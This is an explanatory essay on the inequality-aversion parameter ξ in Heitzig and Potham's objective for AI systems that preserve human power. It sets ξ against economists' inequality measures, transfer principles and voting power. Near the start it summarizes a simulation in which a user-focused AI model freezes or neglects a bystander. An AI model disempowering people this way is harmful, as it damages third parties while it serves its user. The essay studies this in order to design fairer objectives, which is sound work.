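# Choosing an inequality-aversion parameter for distributions of human power

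## How one number moves an average of power from the sum to the minimum

An inequality-aversion parameter is a number that sets how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone badly off than to someone well off. Economists have long used such parameters to compare distributions of income, and they also use them for health. More recently, a few AI safety researchers have proposed building one into an AI system that would protect or increase many people's power, meaning their ability to attain whatever goals they might turn out to have. Many of the system's possible actions would help some people more than others, and some would increase one person's power while reducing another's. The system therefore needs a rule that combines many people's power into a single ranking of outcomes, and the parameter is part of that rule.

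### Why serving several people calls for a rule

An AI assistant can reduce people's power without anyone intending it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates a user, a bystander and an AI assistant sharing a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The assistant was trained to help only the user, either by raising the user's "empowerment", an information-theoretic measure of how far a person's actions influence where they end up, or by inferring the user's goal and acting on it. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been beside an assistant that acted at random. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities. The bystander's empowerment was lower in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the objective and the abilities. Sometimes the assistant actively interfered, as when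 an assistant able to freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. It also disempowered the bystander through neglect. In one layout, a box shut the bystander into a corner, and the assistant left the box there because the user never had a reason to go that way.

These percentages can't be generalized to the world at large, because the grid is cramped and the program that generates the layouts is designed to start the user in a spot where boxes can trap them. But the difficulty Yang and colleagues met when they tried the obvious remedy does generalize. They trained the assistant on the plain sum of the two people's empowerment in 110 layouts. In the 106 where the user-only assistant had harmed the bystander, the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest, and the user collected significantly less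 reward. The sum weights both people equally, but the researchers concede that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize".

They are thinking of weights that depend on a person's role as user or bystander. The weights set by an inequality-aversion parameter depend only on how much power a person has.

### The proposal by Heitzig and Potham

The most developed rule of this kind comes from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Ram Potham, an independent researcher. They designed an objective for an AI system that receives no external reward and never tries to guess what a particular person wants. The system has a model of the world, a model of how people act when they pursue a given goal, and a wide set of possible human goals, from which it calculates how well each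 person could attain each goal. It combines the results into one number per person, then one for everybody at a given moment, and finally one for the whole future. It then favors actions that score well but does not always take the top-scoring one, as a hedge against errors in the measure.

In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham revised the work as a new paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026). In it they prove which axioms lead to which formulas, whereas in the 2025 version they had mostly matched design choices to a list of desired properties. Both versions contain a parameter ξ (xi) for inequality between people and a parameter η (eta) for power that is uneven over time. In 2025 they set ξ to 1. In the revision they require only that ξ be positive, and note that a larger value protects the least empowered more. Neither paper tests the choice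 of ξ. The only experiment, in the 2025 version, has a robot fetch a key and unlock a door for one person, so there is no inequality between people for ξ to affect.

### Power in bits and power in options

For Heitzig and Potham, a goal is simply a set of states of the world, those in which the goal counts as attained. For each possible goal the system estimates the person's capability C, which is the probability that they would reach the goal if they pursued it, discounted for delay. It raises each capability to an exponent ζ (zeta) and adds up the results. The total is the person's number of effective options, X, and its base-2 logarithm is their individual power, I, in bits:

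X = C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …  and  I = log₂ X, so that X = 2^I.

Someone who can attain any one of 8 goals for certain has 8 effective options, or 3 bits. The exponent ζ, which must exceed 1, gives more weight to reliability; the 2026 paper recommends ζ = 2. At that value, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 2 options, or 1 bit. If they can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, they can attain each outcome with probability one half, so they have 4 × (1/2)² = 1 option, or 0 bits. The revision also requires that the present state of the world always satisfy at least one possible goal, so nobody can have fewer than 1 option.

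Power can be measured in options or in bits, and each unit has its use. When choices are independent, their options multiply and their bits add. A person who can pick among 8 jobs and, separately, among 4 towns has 32 combinations, or 3 + 2 = 5 bits. Each extra bit doubles a person's options, so the number it adds depends on how many they already have. Going from 1 bit to 2 adds 2 options, while going from 6 bits to 7 adds 64. Much of the confusion about ξ arises because a rule that is neutral about bits is not neutral about options.

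Individual power also differs from the "empowerment" that Yang and colleagues summed. Empowerment in its original form is the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to future states, and it does not depend on the person's goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant maximizing empowerment can prefer an interface on which every goal is out of reach, provided the interface gives the person enough influence over things that no goal concerns. The two measures differ in ordinary cases too. Over 50,000 randomly generated states, each with eight actions and five outcomes, empowerment averaged 0.585 bits and individual power 1.228 bits (with ζ at 1). Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that either measure is a safe objective by itself. Because the measures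 differ, a value of ξ that seems right for one can't be assumed to suit the other, even though both are in bits.

### The generalized mean

Once each person has a number of options, the system has to combine the numbers. The generalized mean is a family of averages that differ only in an exponent p. For n people it is

M = [(X₁^p + X₂^p + … + Xₙ^p) / n]^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0 from either side, so the geometric mean is used there. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p goes to −∞ it approaches the smallest number in the set.

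Three people with 1, 3 and 6 bits have 2, 8 and 64 options respectively. To find their average for p = −1, we add the reciprocals of the option counts (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/64 = 0.641), divide by three to get 0.214, and take the reciprocal of that to get 4.7 options. The table lists this result and those for other values of p, with the matching values of ξ and Atkinson's ε, which the next part explains.

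| Exponent p | ξ | ε | Mean, in options | Mean, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | −1 | 0 | 24.7 | 4.6 |
| 0 (geometric) | 0 | 1 | 10.1 | 3.3 |
| −1 (harmonic) | 1 | 2 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| −5 | 5 | 6 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| falling without limit (minimum) | rising without limit | rising without limit | 2 | 1 |

Each mean is the number of options that, if all three people had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. With p at −1, everyone having 4.7 options is as good as the three people having 2, 8 and 64. With p at 1, each person would need 24.7 options to match that distribution.

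The influence of the strong also shrinks as p falls. In the harmonic calculation, the weakest person supplies 78% of the sum of reciprocals and the strongest about 2%. At p = −5, the weakest supplies 99.9% of the corresponding sum. The mean there is still 2.5 rather than 2 almost entirely because the sum is divided by three.

The table contains two different sums. For a fixed number of people, p = 1 ranks outcomes by total options and p = 0 ranks them by total bits. The second holds because the logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so 1, 3 and 6 bits, which average 3.33, give a geometric mean of 2^3.33, or 10.1 options. Giving the strongest of the three people one more bit adds 64 options, while giving the weakest two more bits adds only 6, so total options ranks the first change higher even though the second adds more bits.

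### Aggregate power, ξ and ε

The formula for aggregate power in the 2026 paper does not look like a mean. It is

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ)).

The axioms behind it are a separate matter; what it does to a ranking is easy to see. Since X = 2^I, each term 2^(−ξI) is just X^(−ξ), so the bracket holds the same sum as the generalized mean with p = −ξ. Dividing that sum by n, raising it to the power −1/ξ and taking the logarithm gives log₂ M = (P + log₂ n)/ξ, or, turned around,

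P = ξ · log₂ M − log₂ n.

P and M rank all outcomes the same way as long as ξ and the number of people stay fixed. For the three people at ξ = 1, subtracting log₂ 3 (1.58) from log₂ 4.7 (2.23) gives a P of about 0.64. This value matters only in comparison with other values of P. It is not any one person's power, and it is easily negative in a large population.

The condition that the population is fixed matters. If a fourth person with 6 bits joins the three and nobody else's power changes, the harmonic mean rises from 4.7 to 6.1 options, because the newcomer is better off than the average. But P falls from 0.64 to 0.61, because each additional person with finite power adds a positive term inside the logarithm, which has a minus sign in front. An AI whose actions affect how many people exist would therefore behave differently under the two formulas, whatever the value of ξ.

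At ξ = 0, the formula for P can't rank distributions of power, because every term equals 1 whatever anyone's power is. But as positive ξ gets close to 0, the ranking approaches the ranking by total bits, and in this sense ξ = 0 represents the sum. The equal-weight remedy of Yang and colleagues has the same form, but uses empowerment instead of individual power.

Economists would write the same family with a different letter. The British economist Anthony Atkinson introduced, in 1970, a measure of income inequality built on the generalized mean with exponent 1 − ε, where ε (epsilon) is the degree of aversion to inequality. At ε = 0 only the total counts. Setting 1 − ε equal to −ξ gives the conversion

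ε = 1 + ξ.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) explain in economists' terms that constant absolute aversion to inequality in bits is the same as constant relative aversion to inequality in options. The first makes a person's weight depend on how many bits they are behind someone else, and the second on the ratio of their options to that person's. Taking the logarithm turns this ratio of options into the difference in bits.

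The conversion holds only for effective options. Applying ε = 2 directly to 1, 3 and 6 bits gives their harmonic mean, 2 bits, whereas ξ = 1 gives 2.2. Worse, a single person with 0 bits would pull the harmonic mean down to zero, whatever the others had. Converting an ε for income into an ε for options requires an assumption about how options depend on money. If options grow in proportion to money, ε stays the same. But Heitzig and Potham find it plausible that bits grow in proportion to money when people can pay others to make independent choices on their behalf. Doubling a person's money would then square their options, and no single ε for income would correspond to a given ξ.

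### What a value of ξ means in practice

The most useful way to read ξ is as a weight on gains to people with less power. A person with I bits of power contributes a term 2^(−ξI) to the sum inside P, and a smaller sum is better. A small gain in bits shrinks a person's term in proportion to the term's size. Someone with d fewer bits than another person has a term 2^(ξd) times as large, so a small gain to them counts that many times as much per bit. For a 10-bit gap, this factor is 2 at ξ = 0.1, 32 at ξ = 0.5, 1,024 at ξ = 1 and over a million at ξ = 2.

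The number of people affected still matters at any finite ξ. With ξ at 1, a small gain to each of just over a thousand people can outweigh an equally small loss to someone 10 bits below them. In the limit of infinite ξ, only the minimum matters, so gains to others can't outweigh a loss to the person with the least power, however many people gain.

The weights change as people gain or lose power, so larger changes have to be calculated from the terms themselves. If the weakest of the three people with 1, 3 and 6 bits gains one bit, the strongest can lose one bit at ξ = 0 without lowering the average, falling from 64 options to 32. At ξ = 0.5, the strongest can fall to about 9 options. At ξ = 1, the weakest person's term drops from 1/2 to 1/4, so the strongest person's term can grow by 1/4, which takes them down to 1.9 bits, or slightly under 4 options. The rule is then indifferent between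 the original distribution and one in which the strongest person has given up about 60 options so that the weakest could gain 2. That trade could be admirable or absurd, depending on what the options are.

The same value looks mild between people whose power is closer. Heitzig and Potham illustrate ξ = 1 with an example in which everyone has many options. Taking one option from a person who has k of them can be made up for by giving two to someone else who also has k, or five to someone who has 2k. The conversion gives ε = 2, so a person with twice the options counts a quarter as much per option. Four options would therefore fall just short, and five are enough. In bits, the same two people are only one apart, and the worse-off person counts twice as much per bit. This ratio is smaller than the per-option ratio of 4 because one bit for the better-off person contains twice as many options.

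Errors in counting people's options also distort the weights. If the system's model counts only a tenth of the options someone really has, that person gets 10^ξ times the intended weight per bit, which is ten times at ξ = 1 and a hundred times at ξ = 2. This is a real danger because the count depends on how finely the model divides up people's possible goals, and Heitzig and Potham warn that some goals may come in many more variations than others. An error that multiplies everyone's options by the same factor doesn't affect the ranking at a given moment, because it shifts everyone by the same number of bits and leaves their relative weights unchanged.

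A positive ξ also commits the system to the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, which comes from the study of income inequality. Under this principle, moving a fixed amount from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it doesn't reverse their ranks, so 2, 3 and 5 bits must rank above 1, 3 and 6. Heitzig and Potham apply the principle unchanged to bits of power, though whether it suits power is open to dispute.

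## The transfer principle applied to power

The transfer principle began as a claim about money. In 1912 the British economist Arthur Pigou argued that taking income from a rich person and giving it to a poorer one of similar temperament increases total satisfaction, because it meets more urgent wants at the expense of less urgent ones. In 1920 Hugh Dalton used the same idea to compare two distributions of income with the same total and the same number of people. He reasoned that if one distribution could have evolved from the other "by means of a series of transfers of this kind", it is certainly the less unequal of the two (quoted in Ok and Kranich, *The Measurement of Opportunity Inequality*, 1995).

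The transfer principle suits money because, apart from the cost of the transfer, the poorer person gets exactly what the richer person gives up. It is much less clear what stays the same when some power passes from one person to another, or whether power can pass between people at all.

### Transfers and concave functions

Many rules for ranking distributions apply a function f to each person's amount and add up the results. The ranking by aggregate power does this with f(I) = −2^(−ξI). Suppose a transfer moves one unit from someone who has 8 to someone who has 2. The sum rises if f grows more between 2 and 3 than between 7 and 8. For the sum to rise after every transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one, f must be strictly concave, meaning that it grows more and more slowly as the amount increases. The square root, for example, grows by 0.32 between 2 and 3 but by 0.18 between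 7 and 8. If f is a straight line, it grows equally over both steps, so the transfer leaves the sum unchanged. Partha Dasgupta, Amartya Sen and David Starrett set out the link between transfers and concavity in 1973, and Heitzig and Potham rely on their result.

A stronger theorem, which Ok and Kranich trace to the mathematicians Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya in 1934, covers two distributions with the same total. It shows that three conditions are equivalent: a series of transfers from richer to poorer leads from the first distribution to the second; the poorest person, the poorest two, the poorest three and so on have at least as much between them in the second as in the first; and every inequality-averse rule ranks the second at least as high as the first. People who disagree about how much inequality matters can therefore still agree on a large class of comparisons. But the theorem applies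 only when the totals are equal, and whether two totals of power are equal depends on the unit used to measure it.

### Moving a bit and moving an option

If a person with 3 bits of power (8 options) transfers one bit to a person with 1 bit (2 options), each ends up with 2 bits (4 options). The sum of bits stays at 4, but the sum of options falls from 10 to 8, because the stronger person loses 4 options and the weaker person gains 2. If the stronger person transfers 3 options instead, each ends up with 5. The sum of options then stays at 10, and the sum of bits rises from 4 to 4.64.

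Both moves end in perfect equality, and each is a Pigou–Dalton transfer when measured in its own unit. The table gives the generalized mean, in options, of the original distribution and of the result of each move.

| ε | ξ | 8 and 2 options | 4 and 4 options | 5 and 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.2 | 4 | 5 |

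At ε = 0.5, the original distribution is as good as 4.5 options each. Moving to 5 and 5 is therefore an improvement, but moving to 4 and 4 makes things worse, even though economists would call a rule with this value inequality-averse. At ε = 1, 4 and 4 is as good as the original distribution, and it is better only if ε is above 1.

Whatever the amounts, the transfer principle for options requires ε to be above 0, and the principle for bits requires ε to be above 1, which is the same as requiring ξ to be above 0. Anyone who accepts the principle for bits must also accept it for options, because a rule that is strictly concave in bits and counts more power as better is also strictly concave in options. The reverse doesn't follow, because a rule with ε above 0 but no higher than 1 satisfies the principle for options and violates the one for bits.

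When the gap between two people is wide, the transfer principle for bits can favor a large loss of options for one in exchange for a small gain for the other. Suppose one person has 11 bits (2,048 options) and another has 1 bit (2 options). If one bit moves from the stronger person to the weaker, the stronger loses 1,024 options and the weaker gains 2. This is an improvement under every positive ξ, however close to zero. Anyone who adopts the principle in bits therefore accepts this trade, and choosing a small ξ doesn't avoid it.

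*Transfer principles and inequality aversion, with an application to optimal growth* (2001) examines two principles of proportional income transfers, both more egalitarian than Pigou and Dalton's, and derives the limits they place on rules that add up a function of each person's income. Moving one bit of power is proportional in a similar sense, because it halves the stronger person's options and doubles the weaker person's, however many each had to begin with.

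Heitzig and Potham measure individual power on a logarithmic scale partly so that independent choices add up. That is a sound reason for reporting power in bits, but it gives little reason to think that a bit lost by one person and a bit gained by another cancel out. Decibels are logarithmic too, and taking 10 decibels from a loud speaker and giving them to a quiet one can change the total amount of sound. To justify the transfer principle in bits, we would need to judge that doubling someone's options does them about as much good whether they start with 2 or with 2,000, or does them less good if they start with more. That judgment is plausible if the later options are mostly minor variations on the earlier ones. It is less plausible if each new option opens up a different kind of life, and then a person could reasonably accept the transfer principle for options but reject it for bits.

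Heitzig and Potham favor equalizing transfers of power between people because their main worry is human disempowerment, but they adopt the reverse principle when combining one person's chances of attaining different goals. There, moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases the person's power. With ζ = 2, someone with an even chance of attaining each of two goals has 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5 effective options from them, while someone with chances of 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. They support this with the intuition that a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses. The mathematics is the same result about concavity with the sign changed. Both choices are defensible, but they rest on views about reliability and disempowerment, which the transfer principle expresses formally.

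### What economists transfer when opportunities are unequal

In the 1990s several economists tried to extend the theory of income inequality to opportunities. They gave each person a set of options, such as the jobs or schools open to them, and asked when one distribution of these sets is more equal than another. In *Equitable opportunities*, Kranich (1996) derived from axioms a simple rule for two people, which says that the distribution with the smaller difference in the number of options is more equitable. This rule ranks 4 and 4 options above 8 and 2, but it also ranks 1 and 1 above 8 and 2, and it ranks 4 and 4 equally with 5 and 5. It measures only equality, whereas a rule for an AI system that is supposed to increase people's power must also prefer 5 and 5 to 4 and 4.

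In a follow-up paper, *Equitable Opportunities in Economic Environments*, Kranich (1995) calls one person poor relative to another if enlarging the first person's set would make the two more equal. This approach does not start from transfers. He also points out that a third person complicates the comparison. If person 1 is poorer than person 2, giving person 2 more options makes those two less equal, but it may make the whole group fairer by bringing person 2 closer to a still richer person 3. He concludes that nobody should judge the fairness between two people without considering the third. This conflicts with separability, one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms.

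In Ok and Kranich's analogue of Dalton's transfer, the poorer person receives an option that the richer person has, and the richer person keeps it. If one person can take only job *a* and another can take *b* or *c*, an equalizing transfer opens *b* or *c* to the first person too. The published version, *The measurement of opportunity inequality* (Ok and Kranich, 1998), calls this an "equalizing transformation", which is a better name because nobody loses an option. Ok and Kranich also proved a counterpart of the 1934 theorem for two people whose option sets are compared by size. A series of these steps leads from one distribution to another exactly when all inequality-averse rules, suitably defined, rank the second at least as high as the first.

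Comparing sets by size is crude, but the obvious refinement, which breaks ties in size by comparing the best option in each set, fails. Suppose *a* is the best of the three jobs. If the poorer person receives *b*, both people have two options, but the poorer person's best option is better, so they overtake the other. A transfer must not reverse the ranks, so this one is ruled out, as is the transfer of *c*. No series of permitted steps leads even to the distribution in which both people have all three jobs, a result Ok and Kranich found "very troubling".

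The problem is general. Ok (1997), in *On opportunity inequality measurement*, showed that extending Dalton's principle to sets of opportunities is "essentially impossible" for anyone who ranks the sets by something other than their size. According to Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester's (2011) summary of the result in *Ranking Opportunity Profiles through Dependent Evaluation of Policies*, counting is the only complete ranking of sets that is compatible with a reformulated Pigou–Dalton principle and some other basic properties of equality. The example suggests why: if some options are worth more than others, a single option can move a person past someone who was ahead of them, whereas options that all count the same each close the gap by exactly one step.

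However, the count ignores what people want. Ok and Kranich regard this as the main shortcoming of counting, and the same criticism applies to counting effective options. Ok's theorem doesn't directly apply to Heitzig and Potham's count, because that count allows for probabilities, but it too depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. For example, being able to see a doctor adds no more to a person's total than being able to choose a different curtain color equally reliably.

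Economists have found ways around the theorem, each with a drawback. One is to give up on comparing every pair of sets and count a person as better off only if they have every option the other has. Someone who can take a bus or a bicycle is then neither better nor worse off than someone who can take a car. Savaglio and Vannucci (2007), in *Filtral preorders and opportunity inequality*, use a version of this comparison to recover some classic results about income inequality. Real people's options are seldom nested this way, so an AI system would need to add a great deal to such a ranking before it could choose between actions. *Evaluating Allocations of Opportunities* (2022) instead describes a group's opportunities as a probability distribution over outcomes, which it values by expected utility. Aversion to inequality then requires concavity in expected utility. This approach captures the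 differences in value between options that counting leaves out, but it requires knowing how much each outcome is worth, and Heitzig and Potham designed their measure so that the AI wouldn't need to know that.

Other economists kept counting options and looked for rules based on the count. Weymark (2001), in *Generalized Gini Indices of Equality of Opportunity*, adapted the transfer principle to opportunity sets and derived a family of rules related to the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality. Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester describe a family for three people that gives a weight of 1 to the number of options the weakest person has and smaller or even negative weights to the other two. If both of the other weights are 0, the rule is maximin. If the middle person's weight is 0 and the strongest person's is −1, the rule is one of the criteria that Kranich characterized. For people with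 2, 8 and 64 options, this criterion gives 2 − 64 = −62, and taking options from the strongest person improves the score even if nobody else gets them. These weights depend only on a person's place in the order, so the strongest person's weight is the same whether they have 9 options or 9 million, whereas with ξ the size of the gap matters.

This literature lends little support to a positive ξ. Ok and Kranich's copying step takes no options from anyone, so it is an improvement under any rule that counts more options as better. Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester use a stronger axiom, "priority for the poor": if one person has every option that another has, plus others, giving a new option to the poorer person is at least as good as giving it to the richer. For the rules in the table, that requires ε to be at least 0, and so ξ to be at least −1. These results concern single options, and none of them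 shows whether giving one bit to a person with 2 options justifies taking one bit from a person with 2,048.

### Votes, and a total that changes

Power is easier to calculate in a voting body than in general, and a transfer there can change total power even when there is no dispute about logarithms. Lionel Penrose in 1946 and John Banzhaf in 1965 independently proposed measuring a voter's power by how often their vote would decide the outcome if everyone else were equally likely to vote either way.

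Suppose three shareholders have 51, 47 and 2 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. The largest shareholder always decides, so their power is 1 and the others have none. If two votes move from the largest shareholder to the second, the split becomes 49, 49 and 2, and any two shareholders can pass a motion. Each now decides the outcome when the other two disagree, which is half the time, so each has a power of 1/2. The transfer has therefore raised the third shareholder's power as much as the second's, even though the third's votes didn't change. Moving nine more votes from each of the large shareholders to the small one, for 40, 40 and 20, changes no one's power.

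Handing over votes can therefore change total power, even though the number of votes is fixed. In the example, total power rose from 1 to 1.5. Many comparisons of voting power divide each person's figure by the total so that the shares add up to 1, which makes the change look like a pure transfer from the largest shareholder to the other two. But if a motion needed all three shareholders' votes, each would decide the outcome only when both of the others voted in favor, which happens a quarter of the time. The shares would still be one third each, as under majority rule, although everyone would have half as much power. A rule for an AI has to use the undivided figures, or it will rank unanimity as high as majority rule.

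With undivided figures, the transfer principle can rank majority rule above control by one shareholder, but it can't rank unanimity above such control. Moving to unanimity takes 3/4 from the controlling shareholder and gives each of the others only 1/4, so the total falls. Whether the greater equality is worth that loss depends on the degree of inequality aversion.

Even this depends on the measure. Suppose a vote leads to one of two new states of the world, and each shareholder's possible goals are those two states and one goal that is already attained. If we ignore delay and set ζ to 2, the controlling shareholder has 3 effective options and the others have 1.5 each, for a total of 6. Under unanimity, each shareholder can block the motion for certain and gets it passed a quarter of the time, which gives each of them 1 + 1 + (1/4)² = 2.06 effective options. The total rises to 6.19 because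 a guaranteed veto counts for a lot in this measure. Unanimity therefore ranks higher under every rule with ε at 0 or above, whatever the value of ξ.

### Can anyone hand over power?

A more basic objection is that power is a relation between people. The political scientist Robert Dahl suggested in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. If he is right, ending the relation does not transfer power from one person to the other. A freed prisoner, for example, does not acquire the guard's power over prisoners. Some positions of power, such as having the final say in a dispute, are also no longer the same position once two people hold them.

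Heitzig and Potham measure the power to attain goals rather than power over others, but relations between people still affect this measure. Suppose a landowner controls the only road out of a tenant's farm. The tenant has eight possible goals, one attainable at home and seven that require the road, and the landowner is as likely to close the road as to open it. Each of the seven goals then has a capability of 1/2, so the tenant has 1 + 7 × (1/2)² = 2.75 effective options, or 1.46 bits. The landowner can attain 32 goals, half of which require a closed road, and so has 5 bits. A public right of way would give the tenant 8 options, or 3 bits, and leave the landowner with 16, or 4 bits. The landowner would lose 1 bit and the tenant would gain about 1.5, while in options the landowner would lose 16 and the tenant would gain about 5. The change is not a transfer of a fixed amount on either scale,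 because the loss and the gain differ.

The natural reply is that the transfer principle ranks distributions and does not describe how to get from one to another. This reply works in the landowner's case. Starting from 5 and 1.46 bits, an imaginary transfer of one bit would lead to 4 and 2.46, which the principle for bits ranks higher. The right of way leads to 4 and 3, which is better still because the tenant has more and the landowner has the same. The principle therefore favors the right of way, even though no action could produce 4 and 2.46. A rule that added up options would leave the landowner in control, and so would every rule with ε below about 0.7.

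The reply helps less when the stronger person loses more bits than the weaker person gains. Suppose one person falls from 6 bits to 3 so that another can rise from 1 bit to 2. No chain of transfers and pure gains connects the two distributions, so the principle doesn't rank them. The ranking then depends on ξ, with the original distribution better below about 0.55 and the more equal one better above that. Such cases are likely to be common if power is hard to hand over, and they are the ones in which an AI's designers would most want guidance.

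The reply also weakens the case for accepting the principle in the first place. Much of its appeal for income comes from the picture of a coin changing hands, in which the poor person gains something and nothing is lost overall. Without that picture, we are left with the bare claim that 4 options each is better than 8 and 2. That may be true, but it needs an argument based on what options are worth to the people who have them, which the principle's history in economics doesn't provide.

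In practice, an AI system could hand over only resources, such as money, tools or access to information, and equal resources need not mean equal power. Heitzig and Potham consider a system that divides a fixed amount of a resource between two people. It splits the resource equally if a person's power in bits grows in proportion to the resource or more slowly, and even if it grows somewhat faster. If power grows fast enough, the system gives everything to one person. Suppose a person has 0 bits with no units, half a bit with one and 4 bits with two, as might happen with equipment that is nearly useless until it is complete. With two units to divide, the rule gives both to the same person at ξ = 1 and starts to split them only when ξ is almost 2. A system that satisfies the transfer principle in bits can therefore still concentrate the resources that people see it distributing.

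The reply cannot answer one part of the objection. Saying that the principle ranks distributions assumes that a list of individual power levels contains everything relevant to the ranking, which Heitzig and Potham adopt as an axiom. But if a river flooded the tenant's road half the time, and the landowner had no control over this, the tenant would again have 2.75 options. If the landowner also had 5 bits from other sources, the two situations would have the same aggregate power at every ξ, yet many people would say that being at a neighbor's mercy is worse than having a road that floods.

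Their measure partly captures this. It calculates the tenant's chances by averaging over everything the landowner might want, so the landowner's control still counts even if the landowner is kind at present. But the result depends on the list of possible goals. If only a tenth of the landowner's possible goals involve closing the road, the tenant has 6.67 options and would gain only about a quarter of a bit from the right of way. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they did not investigate people's ability to influence other people's power, and they suggest studying it with game theory and empirical work. They also mention measuring groups' collective power instead, which would at least count what people can achieve only together.

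Rejecting transfers of power altogether would not, by itself, undermine their case for a positive ξ. Their proof also holds if an axiom about limited trade-offs replaces the transfer principle. Under this axiom, which doesn't require any transfer of power, some losses to one person are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them.

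## What axioms fix and what they leave open

Proposition 4 in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper derives the formula for P from nine axioms about aggregate power. The axioms determine the shape of the formula and imply that ξ is positive, but every positive value of ξ satisfies all nine.

### The nine axioms

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P0, individualism | P depends only on how much power each person has. |
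| P1, anonymity | It makes no difference who has which amount. |
| P2, continuity and monotonicity | P rises whenever anyone's power rises, and it never jumps. |
| P3, independence (separability) | People whose power is the same in two outcomes have no influence on how the outcomes rank. |
| P4, disempowerment focus | Adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged. |
| P5, delay invariance | Reducing all of everyone's capabilities by the same factor does not change the ranking. |
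| P6, inequality aversion | The transfer principle holds for bits. |
| P7, limited trade-off | Some losses to one person are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person makes up for them. |
| P8, composition additivity | If one person faces two unrelated situations, P for both together is the sum of P for each. |

Most of these axioms come from welfare economics. Heitzig and Potham include P4 because they want very powerful people to carry little weight, and none in the limit.

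Under P0, it doesn't matter whether a person's options depend on a neighbor's goodwill. P1 rules out any priority for the AI's own user. Without it, each person's term in the formula could have its own multiplier, the kind of weight Yang and colleagues had in mind. P8 covers only a single person because the formula's values for unrelated situations don't add up when there are several people. For example, if two people each have 1 bit in each of two unrelated situations, P at ξ = 1 is 0 in each situation but 1 when the situations are combined.

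### From the axioms to the formula

P0 to P3 open the way to a theorem that Gérard Debreu published in 1959. If people unaffected by a choice never influence the ranking, then there is a function f that turns each person's power into a score, and the ranking follows the sum of the scores:

P = F(f(I₁) + f(I₂) + … + f(Iₙ)),

where F and f are both continuous and increasing. Up to this point, every population size could have its own F and f. P4 links a group of n people to a group of n + 1, so the functions must be the same for all sizes. It also sets the score of someone with unlimited power at zero, which makes everyone else's score negative.

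P5 then narrows down f. Suppose everything takes longer, and each person's capability for each goal falls to 90% of what it was. With ζ = 2, everyone keeps 0.9² = 81% of their options, a loss of 0.3 bits each. Any other common factor also takes the same number of bits from everyone, so P5 requires that such a loss never change a ranking. Apart from constants, only three functions pass this test, with ξ standing for any positive number:

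- 2^(ξI), which grows faster and faster;
- I itself, which is a straight line;
- −2^(−ξI), which grows more and more slowly and never reaches zero.

With each of the three functions, the ranking of distributions stays the same when everyone loses d bits. The loss divides every 2^(ξI) by 2^(ξd), lowers every I by d, and multiplies every −2^(−ξI) by 2^(ξd). Two sums that change in the same proportion, or by the same amount, stay in the same order. In terms of options, the functions are X^ξ, log₂ X and −X^(−ξ), which correspond to generalized means with positive, zero and negative exponents, so every finite exponent p is still available at this stage.

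Either P6 or P7 is enough to select −2^(−ξI) over I and 2^(ξI). The transfer principle requires strict concavity, which only −2^(−ξI) has. Limited trade-off rules out the other two because it requires a function with a ceiling. Without one, a large enough gain to one person could make up for any loss to another. P8 then turns the sum into the logarithmic formula for P, up to a scaling constant that Heitzig and Potham set to 1.

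The axioms allow ξ to be any positive number, so ξ = 0.01 and ξ = 100 both satisfy them. For two people 10 bits apart, a small gain to the weaker one counts 7% more per bit than a gain to the stronger one at ξ = 0.01, and more than 10^300 times as much at ξ = 100.

P7 comes closest to fixing ξ. Under the finished formula, no gain to one person can make up for a loss of 1/ξ bits or more to an equally powerful person. That threshold is 10 bits at ξ = 0.1, 1 bit at ξ = 1 and half a bit at ξ = 2. But P7 requires only that some threshold exist, so it doesn't determine ξ. Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 in 2025 based on a judgment about a particular case, the loss of a person's last choice.

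d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, observe that thoroughly rational people can disagree completely about how averse to be to unequal incomes. They think axiomatic theory can hardly settle the dispute, though it can often show which value judgments are compatible. They also note that the theory applies to measures other than utility, including people's sets of opportunities.

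### The axiom that makes ξ positive

Heitzig and Potham treat P6 and P7 as alternatives, but the proof needs neither, because P4 already excludes 2^(ξI) and I, leaving only −2^(−ξI). Both excluded functions grow without limit, so adding a person with ever greater power would push the sum toward infinity whatever power the others had, and P could not stay unchanged.

Someone who finds the transfer principle implausible for bits also has to reject one of the axioms P0 to P5, because together they imply it. The most likely candidates are P3, P4 and P5.

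P4 requires that a person's score have a ceiling, however powerful they become, and that this ceiling be exactly zero. The first requirement makes ξ positive. The ceiling's height makes no difference while the population is fixed, but it determines whether an additional person counts as a gain or a loss.

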